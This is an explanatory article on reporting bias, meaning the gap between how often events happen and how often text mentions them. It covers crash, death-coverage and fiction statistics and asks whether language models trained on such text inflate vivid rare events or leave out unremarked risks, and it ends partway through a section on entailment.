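# Reporting bias in human text and what it teaches language models about rare events

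## What reporting bias is and why it matters for rare events

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, illustrated it with counts from a Google collection of word sequences, which covers roughly a trillion words of Web text from about 2006. The word "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times, almost four times as often as "breathed" (725,034), even though everyone breathes thousands of times a day and most people will never witness a murder. Researchers who mined text for general knowledge often assumed, without saying so, that the more often people write about a thing, the more common it is, and Gordon and Van Durme used the counts to challenge that assumption. They attribute the mismatch to writers leaving out what readers already know and preferring subjects that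 interest people.

*World frequency* is how often an event happens in reality, in a stated population and period, for instance murders per 100,000 residents of one country in one year. *Text frequency* is how often a body of text mentions the event. It equals the world frequency multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the average number of mentions per occurrence. Readers could work out the relative frequencies of events by counting mentions if all events had the same reporting rate, but the rates differ enormously. A single breath is almost never mentioned, while one murder can produce a week of news stories, a trial report and, years later, a podcast.

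Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, describe the result of reporting bias as "over-representing the rare at the expense of the trivial". That is nearly right, but rarity alone does not get an event reported, so text over-represents some rare events and almost entirely omits others. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of a scratch on the left bicep, which may be less common than a pregnancy but which hardly anybody would bother to report.

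### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each word that could come next in a passage (strictly, to each token, which is a word or part of one). To build one, developers first gather and clean an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then train the model to predict the next word in passages from that text. After each prediction, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the word the writer actually used. It slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, to reduce that penalty, then repeats the process for the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage, called pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

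The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual word, and its average over the text is the cross-entropy. Suppose that in some body of text the words "the plane that" continue with "crashed" 80% of the time and with "landed" the other 20%. These figures are invented, but Gordon and Van Durme did find many more references to a plane that crashed than to one that landed. A model that gives "crashed" a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.50, and one that gives it 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives it 0.001, which still greatly overstates the danger of an ordinary flight, has an average penalty of about 5.5. The average is always lowest when the probability equals the word's share in the text. In this example, as the model's probability for "crashed" rises towards 0.8 to match the text, it moves further from the real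 rate of crashes.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training as density estimation, in which the model approximates the distribution from which its training text came. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains that this distribution would match the distribution of events only if the training data consisted solely of faithful reports of events, in the proportions in which the events occur. Real text is far from meeting this condition. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example that a person breathing is more plausible than a person dying, yet a writer is more likely to mention the dying.

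Models also benefit from pre-training on accident statistics, mortality tables and statements that flying is safer than driving. A model may therefore learn both the skewed pattern of mentions and some explicit statements of how often events happen. Which of these its output reflects will depend on the task.

Developers then train the model further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes a typical order of supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as applying the same next-word penalty to pairs of a prompt and a response, to teach the model to follow instructions. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. In the kind of reinforcement learning suited to mathematics and code, a fixed rule checks whether the answer is correct,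 and the model receives a reward if it is.

Training after pre-training does not automatically restore world frequencies. Developers select fine-tuning responses for their helpfulness, as Wagner and Abend point out, so the distribution of those responses also differs from the distribution of events. Rewards apply to single outputs, so a model collects the most reward by putting all its probability on the best response, although developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the pre-trained model. Developers could include questions about how common things are and reward accurate answers. A model might learn a good deal from those questions, but the skew in the original text would remain.

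### Possibilities that nobody considers

Treating a possibility as negligible, in the sense used here, means leaving it out of the outcomes one considers, which is different from assigning it a small probability. For example, a person crossing a room doesn't consider whether the floor will collapse, and so never estimates the chance or decides that it is acceptably low.

It is sensible to cross a room without considering whether the floor will collapse. The ceiling could also fall, or the gas main could explode, and nobody could finish checking every such possibility. But a sagging board or a smell of rot is reason to consider the floor at once.

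Gordon and Van Durme also discuss which true conclusions are worth drawing. "John is a person" implies that John has skin cells, but it is more useful to infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere. They suggest that the bias of text towards the interesting may help here, since it points to the conclusions that matter to people. Similarly, a model that has read many accounts of people crossing rooms, few of which mention whether the floor would hold, might learn not to raise the question. It is much less clear whether the model would also learn, as people do, to raise it when the boards sag.

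### Two opposed hypotheses

*Dismissal by omission* is the hypothesis that a model learns to ignore remote possibilities because ordinary text never raises them. Suppose someone asks a model to plan a party for sixty people in an old upstairs flat. Descriptions of parties deal with the food, the music and the guests. If the hypothesis is right, the model will plan the food and music but not mention the load that sixty dancers put on old joists, even though this is one of the few occasions when the floor's strength is worth considering.

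*Inflation by over-reporting* is the hypothesis that a model learns to overestimate vivid rare events because text is full of them. For example, a traveller might ask a model how likely a visitor to some large city is to be murdered. The model's training text describes thousands of murders in that city, in news reports, crime novels and trial transcripts, but hardly mentions the millions of uneventful visits. If the hypothesis is right, the model's estimate will be too high.

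The same reporting bias could easily make some rare events too prominent in text and others too faint, so the two can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes text as a record in which likely events are under-represented, unlikely ones are over-represented and impossible ones are nearly absent. Murders and air crashes are among the over-represented events. An overloaded floor that has not yet collapsed gives newspapers nothing to report, so it is nearly as absent from text as an impossible event. A model could therefore overestimate how common murders are and miss the danger of the floor, even if it learned about both in the same way.

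A language model could give the same rare event a low or a high probability, depending on how people use the model. Many sentences describe somebody crossing a room, and almost none of them mention the floor. Few sentences say whether a floor held, and presumably most of those are about floors that collapsed, because hardly anyone writes that a floor held. So a collapse is very unlikely to come up after somebody in a story crosses a room, but likely once the text has turned to whether the floor held. Neither probability is the chance that a floor collapses when somebody walks on it. A model continuing a story would use the low probability and leave the collapse out, while a model completing a sentence about the strength of floors would use the high one.

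The hypotheses are also not direct opposites, because inflation concerns estimates that are too high, while dismissal, in its plainest form, concerns what a model leaves out. A model can fail to mention a rare event and still give an accurate estimate for it when asked. Evidence of inflated answers therefore does not refute dismissal in unprompted advice.

### Sentence scores, stated estimates and decision weights

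Researchers can look for these effects in three different outputs of a model, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one. The *sentence score* is the probability that a model gives to a string of words. To compute it, one takes the probability of each word given the words before it and multiplies them all together:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Pre-training directly shapes the probability that a model assigns to a sentence, which is different from the probability of the event the sentence describes. A longer sentence usually scores lower than a short one because its probability is a product of more factors below one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats the probability of a string as depending both on the messages a speaker might want to convey and on how the speaker words them. "Sam gave presents to the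 children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event but can have different scores. Wagner and Abend note that sorting sentences by the event they describe soon gets difficult. For example, it is not obvious where "probably heads" should go in a tally of coin tosses. Even a perfect sum of the scores of all the sentences that describe an event would give only the probability that somebody writes about it.

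A *stated estimate* is the frequency or probability that a model gives in answer to a direct question. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show how it differs from other numbers extracted from the same model. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The probability of "heads" as the next word after "the coin landed on" depends on how often writers mention each outcome, and might be 0.8 if they favour heads. If the prompt asks for a prediction of the next toss, the most accurate strategy is to answer "heads" every time, so the probability of that answer should be 1. Only a question about the chance of heads should get the answer 0.6. Wagner and Abend conclude that asking for the probability outright is the theoretically sound way to get one, unless developers train a separate estimator. They do not claim that current models do it well. A stated estimate can still be wrong because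 the model learned from skewed text.

The *decision weight* of an outcome is how much it counts in a choice. An experimenter infers it from the model's choices. If the value of money is proportional to its amount, and a model acting for a client will pay at most *c* dollars for a policy that pays *L* dollars if some event occurs, the event's decision weight is *c*/*L*. The model does not have to state any probabilities. The weight also reflects factors unrelated to the event's frequency, such as caution learned in fine-tuning.

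Plane crashes show that an event's world frequency, a model's sentence score and the model's answer to a direct question can differ widely. Gordon and Van Durme cite official figures for travel in the United States in 2006, when an aircraft suffered damage about once in 80 million miles. If "crash" covers any damage to the aircraft, the world frequency for a 1,000-mile flight is roughly one in 80,000. A model might still give "The plane crashed" a higher sentence score than "The plane landed", because writers have more to say about crashes. The same model might answer a direct question about the risk with one in 80,000, because its training text included the statistics.

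Suppose the model now arranges the trip and is offered a policy that pays $80,000 if the aircraft is damaged. A fair price would be about one dollar. If the model will pay up to $50, that event has a decision weight of one in 1,600, fifty times its world frequency. If it declines the policy at ten cents, the weight is below one in 800,000. If nobody offers a policy and the model books the flight without considering insurance, it behaves just like the person crossing the room. The booking alone would then suggest that the model dismisses the risk, even though its sentence scores alone would suggest that it inflates it.

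## Which events get written down, and how often

How far text frequency departs from world frequency depends on how unequal the reporting rates are. Take a set of events, such as all the crashes in one country in one year. Let p(e) be the share of those events that are of kind e, and let r(e) be the reporting rate of that kind. The share of mentions that go to kind e is then:

text share of e = p(e) r(e) / Σ p(e′) r(e′)

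The sum covers every kind of event in the set and equals the average reporting rate across all events. Dividing both sides by p(e) shows that the ratio of an event's share of the text to its share of events in the world is r(e) divided by that average. If one kind of crash gets ten times the average number of mentions per crash, its share of the text is ten times its share of the crashes.

To compare just two kinds of event, a and b, one can divide one text share by the other, and the sum cancels:

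text odds of a to b = [p(a) / p(b)] × [r(a) / r(b)]

The odds of one event against another in text equal their odds in the world multiplied by the ratio of their reporting rates. If one event happens a thousandth as often as another but gets a thousand times as many mentions per occurrence, the two appear in text equally often.

### Cars, motorcycles and planes

Gordon and Van Durme compared official counts of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" occur in the Google word sequences. Dividing mentions by crashes gives a rough reporting rate for each type of vehicle.

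| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash | Share of crashes | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.40 | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 | 0.002% | 23.0% |

There were about 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash, but the average plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as the average car crash. As a result, car crashes were mentioned only 2.9 times as often as plane crashes. Plane crashes were also mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, even though there were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash.

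The figure of 7,300 mentions per plane crash is certainly too high, because the crashes come from one country and one year, while the mentions come from Web pages about crashes anywhere and at any time. The same mismatch inflates the rates for cars and motorcycles, but probably by a smaller factor, which would distort the ratios between the rates too. People write about a foreign air disaster for decades, and hardly anyone does that for a foreign car crash. If, relative to the official counts, the Web pages covered a hundred times as many plane crashes as car crashes, the ratio of reporting rates would fall from 18,000 to 180, which is still a very large distortion.

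Many of the mentions are also about the same few crashes. A reporting rate is meant to count this repetition, but as a result the average describes almost no individual event. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a review of research on media reports of suicide, cites a finding that only about 1% of Australian suicides reached the media. It also notes that celebrities' deaths are heavily over-represented among those that do. So a model learns how often an event happens from a skewed count, and it also learns what the event is like from an unusual sample of cases.

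Under the same formula, an event can be almost absent from text. For example, two kinds of accident might each kill one person in ten million every year. Journalists might write a thousand articles about each death from the first kind, because those deaths are spectacular, and only one article per hundred deaths from the second. The accidents would be equally rare, but the first would get 100,000 times as many articles. A model trained on those articles might predict the first kind of accident and never mention the second.

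### Counts where the world frequencies are known or nearly equal

For some pairs of facts nobody needs official statistics. Nearly everyone has eyes and a spleen, so any difference in how often writers mention them must come from the reporting rates. Gordon and Van Durme searched for each body part after "his", "her", "my" or "your". They found about 18.5 million mentions of eyes and 47,216 of spleens, a ratio of roughly 390 to one. For heads and gallbladders the ratio was more than a thousand to one. Similarly, "inhaled" occurs almost six times as often as "exhaled", although everyone who breathes in also breathes out. (People also inhale smoke and medicines, which gives writers more occasions to use the word.)

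In other pairs, the event that happens more often is mentioned less. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. If the typical race had ten runners, these counts would mean that a win was about 57 times as likely to be mentioned as a loss. Writers might avoid saying that somebody who came fourth "lost", so Gordon and Van Durme also searched for neutral phrases such as "took part in the race" and "entered the race", but these occurred only 22,512 times in total. They also found 15,098 cases of "won the academy award" and 4,551 of "nominated for the academy award", even though each award has several nominees.

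In Web text from 2006, "was late" occurs 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Few people can be late fifteen times as often as they are on time, so lateness is probably overreported. These counts don't give a reporting ratio, because nobody has measured how often the people described were late.

Gordon and Van Durme also counted the claims extracted by their program Knext, which parses sentences and turns them into general statements such as "a person may have eyes". Knext extracted the claim that people may be late 31,168 times and the claim that they may be on time 14 times, which widened the ratio from 15 to one to more than 2,000 to one. But the order of murder and breathing reversed, with 16,890 claims about murdering and 41,215 about breathing, partly because Knext discards claims about murder that lack a victim. Filtering text before a model learns from it can therefore shrink,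 enlarge or reverse a distortion, even when the filter's designer wasn't thinking about frequencies.

### Why writers report some events and leave out others

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what people report. They support these hypotheses with examples and a few counts but don't test them against each other.

People seldom say what their readers already expect. They rarely mention that a man has two legs, or add "and then I owned it" after "I paid for the book". The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule of conversation, that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. But a driver describing a crash might well add that the car was a wreck, because the listener couldn't have been sure of that. Expected facts do sometimes get into text indirectly, as when somebody complains that both legs hurt.

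People also report unsurprising things they care about, so expectation can't be the whole explanation. In an account of a forest fire, readers want to know how many homes burned and how many people died, but not how many chipmunks died. Hair colour shows both influences. The Google data has 594,997 mentions of "brown hair" and 382,989 of "red hair", so writers do mention ordinary hair, but red hair is far rarer in the population than those counts suggest.

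Conversely, an unusual fact goes unmentioned if it is trivial, like the scratch on the bicep. This is the hypothesis that matters most for dismissal by omission, because writers have nothing to report about a danger that has not yet done any harm, like the overloaded floor.

Some knowledge hardly ever appears in text because people acquire it before they can talk, or from handling things. For example, solid objects keep their shape, and people can't grab something that is out of reach or walk through walls. A model trained only on text must infer these facts from sentences whose writers took them for granted.

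The bias also differs between genres. Gordon and Van Durme point out that sports pages over-report matches compared with crimes or business news, and that the *National Enquirer* and the *Wall Street Journal* exaggerate different things. The choice of whom to write about can distort a collection as badly as the choice of what to say about them. They repeat a story that Cyc, a database of common knowledge that its makers largely entered by hand, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in the database from that period was.

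### Deaths in the news

Causes of death are a good subject for measuring reporting bias, because governments count them carefully. In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Ritchie, Acisu and Mathieu compared deaths in the United States in 2023 with that year's articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. They included the twelve leading causes of death, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, because the media cover those three so much. The fifteen causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year.

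Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. Coverage was similar across the three outlets, although Fox News mentioned homicide somewhat more often and the *New York Times* mentioned terrorism somewhat more often. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's share of the coverage was over 18,000 times its share of the deaths.

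In terms of the formula, each of those factors is a cause's reporting rate divided by the average rate for the fifteen causes. (The factor for terrorism is close to the ratio between plane and car crashes only by coincidence.) Heart disease and cancer together got about an eighth of the coverage that would match their share of deaths. Terrorism therefore received roughly 140,000 times as much coverage per death as those two diseases.

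The factor is that large partly because terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States in 2023. With ten times as many deaths and the same coverage, it would have been about 1,800. The coverage also included terrorism abroad, in a year when Hamas attacked Israel, while the death toll counted only American deaths. *Does the News Reflect What we die from?* (2025), a summary by Media Cloud, whose article database the study used, gives a factor of nearly 4,000 for terrorism without showing how it was calculated. Either factor is a large distortion, so the exact value matters little here.

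*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), a methodology note with the same title as the main article, explains how the team counted news articles about each cause of death. An article counted towards a cause only if it mentioned the relevant words several times. The list for homicide included "shooting", "assault" and "domestic violence", so articles about people who survived counted too. An article on the price of insulin counted towards diabetes. The team had to exclude articles about golf from the count for strokes because "stroke" is also a golf term.

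Acisu also tried including articles with a single mention, which often at least doubled the number of articles but didn't change the overall pattern much. It mainly made a difference for COVID-19, which journalists often mentioned in passing, and some neglected diseases, which appear in obituaries. With more than 200 national news sources instead of three, cancer and COVID-19 got a larger share of the coverage and terrorism a slightly smaller one, but the distribution was still much closer to that of the three original outlets than to that of actual deaths.

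The looser count is arguably the better one for a language model. A newspaper reader may skip a cause of death in the last line of an obituary, but a model is trained on that line in the same way as on the headline about a murder. The news text that a model learns from is probably a little less lopsided than the published shares, though not by enough to bring heart disease anywhere near its true share of deaths.

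Our World in Data suggests that newspapers cover murders more than heart disease partly because of novelty. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, so the headline would be the same every morning, while each murder has its own victim and story. Readers also prefer such stories, and newspapers depend on readers. Whether a death gets into a newspaper seems to depend on whether there is something to tell about it. This fits Gordon and Van Durme's idea that writers leave out what people expect, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple version of their idea that people report what they value, since most people presumably value not dying of heart disease.

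Acisu's comparison with global causes of death provides a better example of dismissal by omission than heart disease, which is too common to count as one. Malaria and tuberculosis kill huge numbers of people worldwide but few in the United States, where they are remote possibilities that the media hardly mention. An American planning a long trip abroad may still need to consider them.

### Changes over time

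If each cause of death had its own fixed reporting rate, coverage of a cause would double when deaths from it doubled, and anyone who knew the rates could correct for them. In *Death in the news*, Isch tested this with monthly deaths and newspaper articles for fourteen risks in the United States from 1999 to 2020. The data included 823,406 articles, according to Gardiner and Allan in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*. Isch found a relationship, but changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Articles about Alzheimer's disease rose along with deaths from it, while articles about cancer had little relation to cancer deaths.

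The reporting rate varies, so a single measurement isn't enough to correct for it. A model trained on twenty years of newspapers can't easily infer from the number of murder stories whether murders went up or down.

Isch also reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Terrorism had nearly 12,000 times the reporting rate of heart disease. This ratio is much lower than the one for 2023 in the Our World in Data study, probably in part because Isch's period includes the nearly 3,000 deaths of September 11, 2001. A single day can change the estimated reporting rate of a rare event by a large factor, so any such estimate is rough.

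A new danger can get heavy media coverage even when it kills very few people. In *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media* (2008), Bomlitz and Brezis compared media reports from 2003 with American death figures. SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people but generated over 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed nearly a million. Among the risks they examined, deadlier ones tended to get less coverage.

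Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (2020), found a less clear pattern when they sorted deaths by the underlying behaviour or exposure instead of the disease. The correlation between the ranking by deaths and the ranking by coverage was −0.02, which is practically zero. Tobacco got the least coverage, about 169,000 mentions a year, although it caused nearly 16% of deaths. Poor diet got the most, with 1.1 million, even though it is not a dramatic cause of death. People write about food for many reasons unrelated to death. Whether text neglects a common danger can therefore depend on how the danger is defined, since articles about heart disease are scarce even though articles about the food that helps cause it are plentiful.

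### Deaths in fiction

A novelist can write about a murder that never happened. Dividing all mentions of murder, real and invented, by the number of real murders still gives a reporting rate, but that rate no longer measures how much attention each real murder receives. For events that never happen, such as dragon attacks, the rate is undefined because there are no occurrences to divide by.

Studies of death in fiction mostly deal with television, radio and film. These stories enter a language model's training text through scripts, episode summaries and fan pages, and the studies give some idea of which events storytellers choose. *Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television* (Crayford, Hooper and Evans, 1997) followed the characters of *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* from 1985 to 1997. Deaths in *Coronation Street* were 353% of the number expected at national rates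 for people of the same ages, and deaths in *EastEnders* were 771%. The *EastEnders* estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 17 deaths, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (415% to 1,127%) is about four times the national rate.

Crayford and colleagues also looked at the causes of death, adding two more soap operas, *Brookside* and *Emmerdale*. Accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes made up 64% of the deaths on screen and only 3.2% of deaths in the United Kingdom. This twentyfold difference mostly reflects who dies in each population. Soap opera characters tend to die young, at ages when accidents and violence cause a much larger share of deaths, while most people who die in the United Kingdom are old. After Crayford and colleagues allowed for age and sex, the share of deaths from external causes was still 2.7 times what would be expected.

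Not all drama has such high death rates. Stepney (2011), in *A series of unfortunate events?*, made the same kind of calculation for *The Archers*, a BBC radio serial about a farming village. Of the 115 characters that listeners knew about, 15 died in twenty years. That comes to 7.8 deaths per 1,000 men a year and 5.2 per 1,000 women, slightly below the national rates of 8.5 and 5.8. Births were only about half as common as in real life. But three accidents and a suicide accounted for 27% of the deaths, roughly seven times the expected share. Four deaths are not much evidence, as Stepney acknowledges, but the results suggest that fiction can have a realistic overall death rate and still exaggerate the share of deaths from accidents and suicide.

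In *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film*, Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2025) compared 68,535 film deaths with American deaths in 2021. The film deaths came from Cinemorgue, a website where fans record how actors die on screen. Films over-represented suicide and accidents and under-represented all the other leading causes. Among the film deaths where they could infer the actor's gender from the name, there were 2,382 suicides and 648 deaths from heart disease, or 3.7 to one. In the United States, heart disease killed about 14 times as many people as suicide did. The ratio of suicides to heart disease deaths was therefore about 53 times as high in film as in the American data.

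The comparison is uneven because the films come from many countries and go back to 1895. Fans may also be more likely to record a memorable death than a quiet one, which would add a further reporting bias. Most film deaths fell outside the leading causes, in a category that would include murders. *This is the End*, a study of popular films, similarly found that most of the main death-related events were attacks and few were medical.

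Fiction can also make the world look safer than it is. Casarett, Fishman and colleagues, in *Epidemiology and prognosis of coma in daytime television dramas*, followed 64 characters in nine American soap operas who were unconscious for at least a day. Fifty-seven recovered fully and five died, a far better outcome than real coma patients have. A sudden awakening after two weeks in a coma makes good television, as a murder does. If over-reporting inflates a model's estimates, a model that learned from such stories should overestimate how often rare good events happen, as well as rare bad ones.

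### How much of the training text is news or fiction

The distortions in a collection of text come from the kinds of writing in it. A cause's share of all the deaths mentioned is the average of its shares in news, fiction, reference works and so on, weighted by the proportion of mentions that come from each. Suppose homicide makes up half the deaths mentioned in news and 5% of those mentioned elsewhere. If news supplies 1% of all mentions of deaths, homicide's overall share is about 5.5%. If news supplies 19%, the share is about 13.6%. The homicide figures are invented, but the two proportions of news are close to what developers have reported for their training text.

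*ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a family of small models for classifying and indexing text. In the first and by far the largest stage of their English training, 79% of the tokens came from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of Web pages, and 0.8% came from a dedicated collection of news. News rose to 3.8% in the second stage and was absent from the third. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) describes a similar kind of model for Polish. News made up 18.7% of its main training text and 28% of the part that came from Common Crawl, a public archive of Web pages.

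The language and the choice of sources explain some of the difference, but the two reports also count different things. The *ModernELECTRA* figure covers one source that contains only news. Newspaper articles in the Web collection count as Web text, so the 0.8% is better understood as a minimum. The developers of the Polish model ran a simple classifier over their documents and counted everything that looked like news, wherever it came from. Their method is more useful for studying reporting bias, although its shares are only approximate.

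Fiction and reference works present the same problem. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default? (2026)*, an audit of widely used training collections, reports that BookCorpus, a set of unpublished novels, has 1.28 billion tokens and Wikipedia has 4.3 billion. RefinedWeb, a collection of Web pages, has 600 billion. If a developer simply combined the three, the novels would be about 0.2% of the total and Wikipedia 0.7%. But people also post stories and reference material on ordinary websites, and a developer can give a small collection more weight by repeating it several times during training.

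Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Organize the Web* that current models learn overwhelmingly from crawled Web pages, and that additions such as Wikipedia are small by comparison. To find out what those pages contain, they trained classifiers to sort a collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. For example, a page could be classified as science and technology by topic and academic writing by format.

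Wettig and colleagues also found that filters meant to pick out good writing change the mix of subjects. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which selects pages for educational value, favored a mix similar to one they had tuned for a test of academic knowledge. That tuned mix contained much more science and technology than the original pages, and also more history and health. Such a filter might well raise the share of text about heart disease and lower the share of news about shootings, although they did not count either.

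Outsiders can't do this calculation for most leading models. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, notes that developers who release a model's weights rarely disclose what was in its training data, and that disclosure is becoming less common. Essential AI released a collection of 24 trillion tokens with every document labeled by subject and type, so anyone can separate the news from the rest and count the murders in each. The results would describe that collection, but a model trained on a different mix could have learned from quite different proportions.

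## What can be learned from what writers leave out

Writers may leave out an event because it is certain, trivial, or so unlikely that nobody considers it. Somebody who describes crossing a room doesn't mention that she breathed, because readers already know it, or that her sleeve brushed the door frame, because they don't care, or that the floor might have collapsed, because she never thought of it. People can easily tell these omissions apart from experience, but a model that learns only from text has to infer the difference from the text.

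### Why counts cannot separate the reasons

Because text frequency is the world frequency p multiplied by the reporting rate r, a single count fits many pairs of p and r. Suppose a collection holds a million accounts of somebody crossing a room, and ten of them mention a particular event. Any of these explanations would produce the ten mentions:

| Event | p (per crossing) | r (mentions per occurrence) | Mentions per million accounts |
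|---|---|---|---|
| She breathes | 1 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Her sleeve brushes the door frame | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| The floor gives way | 0.00001 | 1 | 10 |

The figures are invented, and the one for floors is much too high. More text would not solve the problem, because ten million accounts would contain about a hundred mentions and all three explanations would still fit the data. Statisticians call a quantity "not identified" when even unlimited data of the same kind would leave several values equally possible.

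Counting mentions of the opposite outcome helps only a little. Suppose writers mention planes that crashed three times as often as planes that landed, and we know that they report the less common of two outcomes at a higher rate. Then crashes are either less common than landings or more than three times as common. The assumption rules out only the values in between, so we still can't tell which outcome is more common.

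A reader needs to learn how often an event happens (p) or how often it is reported when it does (r) from somewhere else. Official statistics give p directly, and some of them are in the training text. The reader could also estimate r from similar events whose frequency is known, for instance by assuming that collapsed floors are reported at the same rate as house fires. That is risky, since reporting rates differ so much even between causes of death. The remaining source of information is the wording, because writers use different kinds of sentence for an event that is certain and one that is only a remote possibility.

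### Recipes and meteor strikes

Thousands of recipes don't mention meteor strikes. A model trained on them learns that dough rises after it is kneaded, and that a recipe will almost certainly not mention a meteor. That prediction about recipes is correct, and a model that raised the possibility of a meteor strike at every step would be useless.

Silence about an event can also be evidence that it is rare. If a meteor hit somebody's kitchen, people would write about it, so the lack of such stories suggests that it seldom happens. The strength of this evidence depends on r, the chance that an account mentions the event if it occurred. If none of N independent accounts mentions the event, its probability p is below about 3/(N × r) with 95% confidence. For 100,000 accounts, this limit is 3 in 100,000 if writers would always mention the event, and 3 in 100 if only one writer in a thousand would.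 If only one in 100,000 would, the formula gives a limit above 1, so the lack of mentions doesn't rule out any value of p.

Recipes are close to this last case. A recipe gives general instructions rather than an account of one afternoon's cooking, and its writer leaves out nearly everything that went wrong. Cooks burn their fingers and set off smoke alarms all the time, but most recipes mention neither. A model that inferred from recipes alone that meteors are a negligible danger would have equally good grounds for dismissing burns, because remote dangers and common ones that nobody writes up are both missing from the text.

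Other kinds of text can resolve the ambiguity for meteors and burns, because newspapers report meteor strikes and parents ask about burns on forums. They help much less with the overloaded floor, which leaves no record until it collapses. The many accounts of people crossing rooms safely don't help much either, because hardly any of those rooms held sixty dancers. Even if we could put a very low upper limit on the risk of an ordinary floor collapsing, we would learn little about the risk for this one.

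### Grice's maxim of quantity

Grice's maxim of quantity holds that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. It also lets listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If a friend says that she took the train to Leeds, the listener concludes that it arrived, because she would have mentioned a derailment. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) describes a related idea from the linguist Stephen Levinson, that a plain description suggests the typical case and a speaker who means something else has to mark the difference.

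Gordon and Van Durme point to work at Oregon State University that applied this reasoning to learning rules from text. If one fact usually implies another, writers tend to state the first and mention the second only when it is false. People seldom add that a Canadian citizen was born in Canada, but they do write "an Egyptian-born Canadian". A program that counts only stated birthplaces would therefore find too many exceptions. It can allow for this habit by treating a missing birthplace as weak evidence for Canada.

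This reasoning applies only to things the speaker knew about and would have thought worth mentioning. The friend would have mentioned a derailment, but she couldn't have mentioned a crack in the rail that nobody had found. Her silence is good evidence that the journey went normally, but very poor evidence that it was safe. This matters for dismissal by omission because a model could correctly learn from millions of such reports that journeys normally end well, while learning almost nothing about the size of the remaining risk.

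### Sentences that reveal what is normal

Writers reveal what they take for granted, though they seldom state it. Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions from which a program could recover this knowledge. One is presupposition, in which a sentence treats something as already known. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people use money to buy things.

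In a disconfirmed expectation, the writer notes that something expected didn't happen. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that people in such crashes may get hurt. Some of these sentences also imply a rough frequency. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. Shwartz and Choi later used disconfirmed expectations to test language models.

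Writers can implicitly deny a generalization by specifying a detail. "The tree had no branches" would be an odd thing to write if trees usually had none. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" supports only the weaker inference that pencils are not always blue.

These constructions can help separate the three reasons writers leave an event out, because each reason should leave a different pattern of exceptions. Writers rarely mention breathing, but they do mention that someone stopped breathing or held their breath. They mention neither a trivial event, such as the brush of a sleeve, nor its absence. They mention a remote event when it happens, often at length, but seldom mention its absence, since "I crossed the room, but the floor didn't collapse" would make no sense without an earlier reason for worry. A model sensitive to these patterns could learn that breathing is normal and a collapsing floor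 is not, even if text mentioned both equally often.

A danger that nobody has noticed produces neither reports nor denials, so it looks trivial. The constructions also tend to reveal what follows from an event rather than how often it happens. The sentence about Sally, for example, is evidence about injuries in crashes but not about the number of crashes. Reporting bias affects these constructions too. Even when writers are only identifying a plane, as in "the plane that landed", they mention crashes more often than landings.

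### A theorem about what goes without saying

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that in one idealised setting, whether one sentence entails another can be determined from a model's probabilities. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so someone who says the first has no reason to add the second.

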